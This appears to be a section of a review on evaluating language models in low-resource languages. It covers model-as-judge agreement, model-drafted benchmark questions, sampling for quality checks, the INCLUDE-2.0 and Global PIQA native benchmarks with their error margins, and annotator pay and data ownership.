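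Studies that have made this comparison report widely varying results. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a model judge and a native Swahili speaker on whether pairs of English and Swahili answers were similar. In one pair on which they disagreed, the English answer said some people were "still learning", while the Swahili answer dismissed their behaviour as *utoto tu* ("just childishness"). The model rated the two as similar, but the speaker considered the Swahili much harsher.

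Agreement of 95% can overstate how well a judge matches the speaker, because if nearly all the pairs are similar, a judge that always answers "similar" will agree with the speaker most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the speaker each call 95% of the pairs similar. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 95% would give a kappa of only 0.47. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement can substantially overstate the consistency of model judges for this reason.

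*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages gave to 100 answers from a language tutoring system. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the model. The gap was smallest for how natural the text sounded and larger for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and the scores differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. Earlier research on GPT-4, cited in the review of 33 papers, found that the model tended to score too high instead, especially in lower-resource languages. Researchers therefore can't correct a model's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

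A judge can also give consistent results that differ from people's. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked stretches of text in AI-written stories in five African languages and assigned each a category. Across repeated runs, 76% to 91% of the categories agreed. Against human annotators' marks, however, the model's F1 score for exact matches, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. Exact matching is a strict standard, but the scores were still low, at 0.46 and 0.41, when only the category had to match. The annotators also disagreed with one another more than the model's runs did.

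Small models can fail even to judge consistently. *BabelJudge* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. In Swahili, it chose the same answer in both orders only 48% of the time. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether model judges gave the same verdict on the same content in 25 languages. Average agreement was around 0.3 on a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, and it was particularly poor in low-resource languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

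The best results come from IcelandicQA, where the judge has an easier task. GPT-4o receives the question, the model's answer and a correct answer that a speaker has already checked, and rates the model's answer poor, fair or excellent. Its kappa with human raters was between 0.75 and 0.91. It showed no sign of favouring its own answers: it rated them higher than the human raters did in 1% of cases, compared with 4.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Because the judge has a correct answer to compare with, it mostly doesn't need to know Icelandic history, though it still has to read Icelandic.

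### What the drafts are good for

Language models can write tests for languages that other methods have missed. MultiWikiQA covers 306 languages, compared with 122 language variants in Belebele, the widest human-translated reading test. MultiWikiQA's questions also come from articles in each language, so they can cover local people and places that a translation of MMLU leaves out.

People can still choose the topics when a model writes the questions. *Daisy* (Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) takes its topics from the Danish Culture Canon, a list of important Danish works that a committee drew up in 2006. A model then wrote questions from the Wikipedia page on each work. The best of the five models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 0.27 out of 1. The scores may understate the models' knowledge of Danish culture, because they depend on the words an answer shares with the reference answer,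 so a correct but wordy answer loses points.

A model can also write new questions whenever developers have had time to train on the old ones. If the questions are about this month's news, a model that finished training last year cannot have memorised the answers. Questions from Wikipedia offer less protection, because most models have probably seen the articles.

Drafts can also save speakers' time, which matters because few people have the necessary training. Suppose a team wants 500 good questions. Writing them from scratch at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. If 43% of the drafts are right, as in Faroese, a speaker would have to read about 1,170 drafts to find 500 good ones, which would take 39 hours at two minutes each. Drafts no longer save time if each takes more than about six minutes to check, which could easily happen with questions on medicine or law.

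### How many questions must a speaker check?

A speaker who can't check every item in a test can still estimate its quality from a random sample. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. A speaker who finds no faults in 59 random items can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all items are faulty. A sample of 59 is enough whether the test has 5,000 questions or 50,000.

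If the speaker finds any errors, the sample must be larger to support the same conclusion. The table shows how many items a speaker must check to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Faults found | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The team should choose the sample size in advance, because a speaker who keeps reading until the numbers look good will approve too many bad tests.

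Serious problems show up after far fewer items. If half the items in a test are faulty, the chance that ten random items are all valid is less than one in a thousand. An Icelandic speaker could have discovered the problems in MultiWikiQA in half an hour. Smart's volunteers already read 50 questions each. If they had also seen the articles, checked the answers and found no faults, that would have put the error rate below about 6%. Checking 59 items in each of the 306 languages would take about 600 hours at two minutes per item, or two hours per language, but someone would have to find a willing speaker of each.

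These limits cover only the faults that the speaker notices. A second check of the 1,759 Faroese drafts that the first reviewer had approved found errors in 41. If a speaker notices 80% of faults, a limit of 5% on noticed faults corresponds to a limit of about 6% on all faults.

Faults may also cluster in one part of a test. If the questions are drawn from a Wikipedia with thousands of computer-generated entries on towns, a random sample may contain mostly questions about towns and very few about history or medicine. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling as a minimum, in which the speaker checks a separate random sample from each part. To show that the error rate is below 5% in each of four subjects, the speaker would need to check 59 items from each, 236 in all, and find no faults.

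## What do tests written by native speakers add, and what limits them?

A native benchmark can test knowledge that no English test covers, such as how to cook a local dish or which traffic rules apply in another country. Benchmark makers can collect questions from existing exams or ask speakers to write new ones. INCLUDE-2.0 is the largest recent example of the first method and Global PIQA of the second. Each covers around a hundred languages, but many of their scores are hard to compare and some are based on very few questions.

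### INCLUDE: questions from local exams

Schools and government offices already write multiple-choice questions in many languages. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) collected such questions in 44 languages, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) extended the collection to 91 languages and 86 countries. It now has more than 220,000 questions from school and university exams, professional certificates, and tests for driving and boating licences. Software extracted the questions, then native speakers checked them against the originals, corrected mistakes, and removed questions that depended on a picture or table.

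The collection covers 32 African languages, 13 of them spoken in Nigeria, and is the largest set of factual questions in African languages so far. It includes 1,837 questions in Ga, a language of Ghana, and 1,395 in Tyap, a language of Nigeria. Masakhane, a network of African language technology researchers, helped the team find contributors.

Romanou and colleagues divided the questions into four types. Some questions have the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics problems, while others have answers that depend on the country, such as the voting age. The other two types cover well-documented facts about a place, such as a major war, and local knowledge that rarely appears outside the language, such as folk customs and traditional instruments. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in the original languages. Guessing would score 25%. Gemma 4 31B was the best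 open model.

| Model | Same everywhere | Depends on country | Well-documented facts | Local knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

All four models did worst on questions about local knowledge. This is partly true by definition, because a question counts as local knowledge if its answer is hard to find in English sources, and models learn mostly from English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions, so it may have put ones it found difficult into that group. But it agreed with two human annotators on about 80% of a sample of 100 questions, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

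The models also answered the same questions translated into English by GPT-5.5. Gemini's score on local knowledge fell 11.9 points, from 75.2% to 63.3%, which suggests that it recalls local facts better in the local language. But its score also fell 5.6 points on questions with the same answer everywhere, so translation errors may explain around half of the drop on local knowledge.

### Global PIQA: items from everyday life

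For *Global PIQA* (2025), Chang, Arnett and colleagues asked speakers to write about everyday life instead. The project is named after PIQA, an English test of practical common sense. Each item the speakers wrote has a prompt and two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50% on average. In an example from the call for contributions by MRL (2025), a workshop on multilingual models, a light metal cup falls off a counter, and the correct answer is that it bounces rather than shatters.

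The organisers recruited contributors through mailing lists, social media and groups such as Masakhane, and gave them less than three months to write at least 100 items per language. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. Another read their items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. The current version, from 2026, covers 141 language varieties and involved more than 350 people in over 65 countries.

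A Yoruba item of this kind might ask whether to stir the yam flour for *àmàlà*, a stiff porridge, into boiling water or hot oil. Most Yoruba speakers know the answer is boiling water. A translated English test would be unlikely to mention *àmàlà*, let alone check whether a model knows how to make it. Finnish contributors wrote about saunas and reindeer, and Korean contributors about military service. The contributor who wrote one Hebrew set warned that translation could change which answer is correct.

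Some items are less local than the label "native" suggests. One Hindi contributor wrote items in English, machine-translated them and corrected the result. In the final test, all 100 Yoruba items contain something specific to the culture, but only 16 of the Swahili ones do. Even when an item names a local dish, the rest of the sentence may be enough to answer it.

Native speakers also make mistakes. A second review changed 7.3% of the items they wrote. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, contributors replaced 22 of the 100 items because they made no sense.

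Scores are high in most languages. On the native items, the best model for each language got 96% right in English, 98% in Hausa, 93% in Amharic and 90% in Swahili and Yoruba. Fifteen people who took the test in 12 language varieties averaged 95.1%, so the best models are at or near human level in many languages. But the best score was only 72% in Lingala, a major language of central Africa, and 59% in Burushaski, spoken mainly in northern Pakistan.

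### How wide are the error margins?

If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, an approximate 95% interval for its score is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Thellmann and colleagues used 224 Estonian questions from INCLUDE. For a model that gets 70% of them right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 224), or 0.06, so the interval runs from 64% to 76%. With 100 items, as in Global PIQA, a score of 90% has about the same margin. Halving the margin requires four times as many items, and a margin of two points around a score of 70% requires about 2,000.

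The best score among many models calls for extra caution because chance can raise it. Chang and colleagues tested 146 models, and if all of them had guessed independently on 100 two-option items, the highest score would probably have been about 63%. The best score in Burushaski is lower than that, so it is no evidence that any model understands the language.

Small samples make it hard to name the best model for a language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average on INCLUDE-2.0, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those 36. In Kannada, a language of southern India, GPT-5.5 came first by one question out of 541.

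A large benchmark can also have very few questions for some languages or countries. INCLUDE-2.0 has 24,102 questions in Persian but only 152 in Esan, a Nigerian language. Of its 491 Swahili questions, 482 come from Kenya and nine from Tanzania, where Swahili is the national language, so the Swahili score almost entirely reflects performance on Kenyan exams.

### Different exams and faulty questions

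Exams differ in subject and difficulty, so Romanou and colleagues warn against using INCLUDE-2.0 to compare a model's knowledge across languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.2% in Gujarati and 46.3% in Ga, but the Gujarati exams may be easier.

Faulty questions may explain some of the low scores. In Galician, a language of north-western Spain, the top model got only 31.7% of 350 questions right. Yet the best models got 99% right on both the native and the translated Galician items in Global PIQA. Mistakes in the answer key or the extracted questions would explain the low score better than poor knowledge of Galician. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, Gemini scored 23.3%, slightly below chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B came first with 27.0%. An Oromo speaker should check the answer key before anyone concludes that Gemini can't read Oromo.

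The same doubt applies to what Romanou and colleagues call "knowledge-dark" questions, which 23 models as a group answered no better than chance in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of all questions about local facts, but 34.2% of those from Ghana and 30.0% of those from Nigeria. Romanou and colleagues infer that the models probably lack the knowledge. But on about half of the knowledge-dark questions from those two countries, the models did significantly worse than chance, so they must often have preferred the same wrong answers, as judged by the answer key. Either a shared misconception or an error in the key could explain this.

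### Training data, licences and missing exams

Models may already have seen some of the questions in training. About 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 is new, but the rest comes from public benchmarks in high-resource languages. If models trained on them, their scores would rise mainly in those languages, and the gap between high- and low-resource languages would look larger than it is. Some of the new questions may also have been online for years, for example on an education ministry's website.

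Licences offer only limited protection. The terms of Global PIQA forbid developers to train models on it or use it to generate training data, but the items are public, so a web crawler can still copy them. Exam papers can raise a copyright problem, because an exam board may own the rights and refuse to let researchers republish its questions.

Many languages have no exams to collect, because schools don't teach them or teach in them. Test questions about everyday life require only a speaker who can write the language. Global PIQA could therefore include Tunisian Arabic, which has no standard spelling. Even so, all the languages it includes from North and South America originally came from Europe. A language that its speakers don't write would need a spoken test.

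### Are there enough people to judge the answers?

Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that the number of models and tests is growing much faster than the number of people able to judge the results. "Annotation" here means writing, labelling or judging examples. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a letter or medical advice needs a reader who knows the language and culture well enough to tell whether it is accurate, natural and safe. In many languages, few people have both the skill and the time to do this.

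Marivate supports the argument with counts of the languages each kind of technology reaches. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in AfroBench and 20 have a language model built for their region. In Southeast Asia, one large collection of datasets covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages. Marivate also cites evidence of underpaid annotators, volunteers who tire and drop out, and early datasets with only one annotator per language.

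The counts show how few languages have tests and tools, but they don't include the people who could judge a model's output, and they don't show that the shortage of such people is getting worse. Marivate, who works in African language technology, acknowledges that the evidence is strongest for Africa. Jin and colleagues had trouble finding Hindi medical experts, and Adjovi and colleagues had trouble finding confident readers of Fongbe, which is some evidence of a shortage.

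Hundreds of people helped write Global PIQA without pay. This need not contradict Marivate, because they had to write the test only once, while speakers have to judge free-form answers again for every new model. If three speakers all read 200 answers from each of five models, at three minutes per answer, one round takes 150 hours of work per language. By contrast, running seven commercial models on all of Global PIQA cost about $314.

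Annotators can save time by judging only the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can identify these items by estimating how difficult each one is and how well it distinguishes between test-takers. Marivate points out that the method first needs a fair number of human judgments, which the languages with the least data don't have.

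### Pay, credit and ownership

People who collected new questions for INCLUDE-2.0 could choose between money and co-authorship. The basic rate rose from $0.50 per question for the smallest contributions to $0.70 for those of more than 1,200 questions, with small bonuses for extra work and a variety of subjects. At $0.50 per question, a contributor would earn $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each question, or $6 an hour by spending five. After the first 2,000 questions, the rate dropped to five cents per question. That may be reasonable for copying a large set of clean files, but it's too low for careful checking.

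Global PIQA offered contributors only co-authorship. Its organisers argue that this gives contributors a reason to write good items, and that many contributors will use the test in their own work. A publication is worth much less to a farmer or schoolteacher than to a researcher, so the offer also affects who takes part. Marivate warns that global projects may attract too many emigrants and people with good internet access, and too few people who live where the language is spoken.

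Contributors can also lose credit for political reasons. Chang and colleagues removed the data and names of contributors at institutions under US sanctions, because the rules of major publication venues would otherwise have prevented peer review.

Co-authorship doesn't give a community control over later uses of its data. Marivate names several licences and frameworks meant to give that control, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License and the Esethu Framework. Marivate also suggests that commercial users share revenue with the communities that own the data, and cites Karya in India as an example of a different economic model. A community could keep its test in a repository with controlled access, which would also help keep the questions out of training data but would make it harder for outsiders to check published scores or look for faulty items.

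### Combining translated and native items

Several benchmarks use both translated questions to compare languages and questions written by native speakers to test local knowledge. For the translated part of Global PIQA, two English speakers wrote 109 questions with four options each, avoiding local customs. Google's Gemini models translated the questions into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.

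Even some of these questions could not be translated well. In at least 25 varieties, one verb means both "melt" and "dissolve", so a question about sugar no longer worked. The organisers dropped six questions from every language, leaving 103. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has its own words for only three colours, so the translator adapted the English words for blue and yellow. Ekpeye, also from Nigeria, has no terms for north, south, east and west, so its version lost two more questions.

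The table compares the best scores on the two parts. Because guessing earns 25% on the translated part and 50% on the native part, the table also gives adjusted scores, where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Language | Translated | Native | Translated, adjusted | Native, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 96% | 100 | 92 |
| Swahili | 98% | 90% | 97 | 80 |
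| Yoruba | 93% | 90% | 91 | 80 |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89 | 44 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55 | 78 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47 | 92 |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16 | 50 |

Chang and colleagues interpret the drop in Lingala as a sign that models handle the language better than the culture, but harder or faulty native items could produce the same drop. In Isoko, another Nigerian language, models score higher on the native part, although a model that is poor at Isoko should struggle with both parts. The native Isoko items are probably easier, or the translated ones contain errors. Asking a few more speakers to take both parts would help settle this. If they also found the native Lingala items difficult, we could infer little about the models from the low score.

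The translated part is still useful for comparing languages. On it, the open model Gemma 4 31B averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. Differences between exams can't explain this gap, though translation errors may contribute to it.

INCLUDE-2.0 instead pairs each native question with an English translation. A developer could use the labelled MMLU questions from Singh and colleagues as the translated core of a test, but would have to add native questions from another source.

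Another option is to keep the form of the questions constant and change only their content. For *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), native speakers filled in 100 templates with local details, covering seven types of reasoning and 22 aspects of culture. A template could, for instance, ask which of two festivals comes first in the year. The reasoning would be the same in every language, though a model's training data may still include more about one country's festivals than another's.
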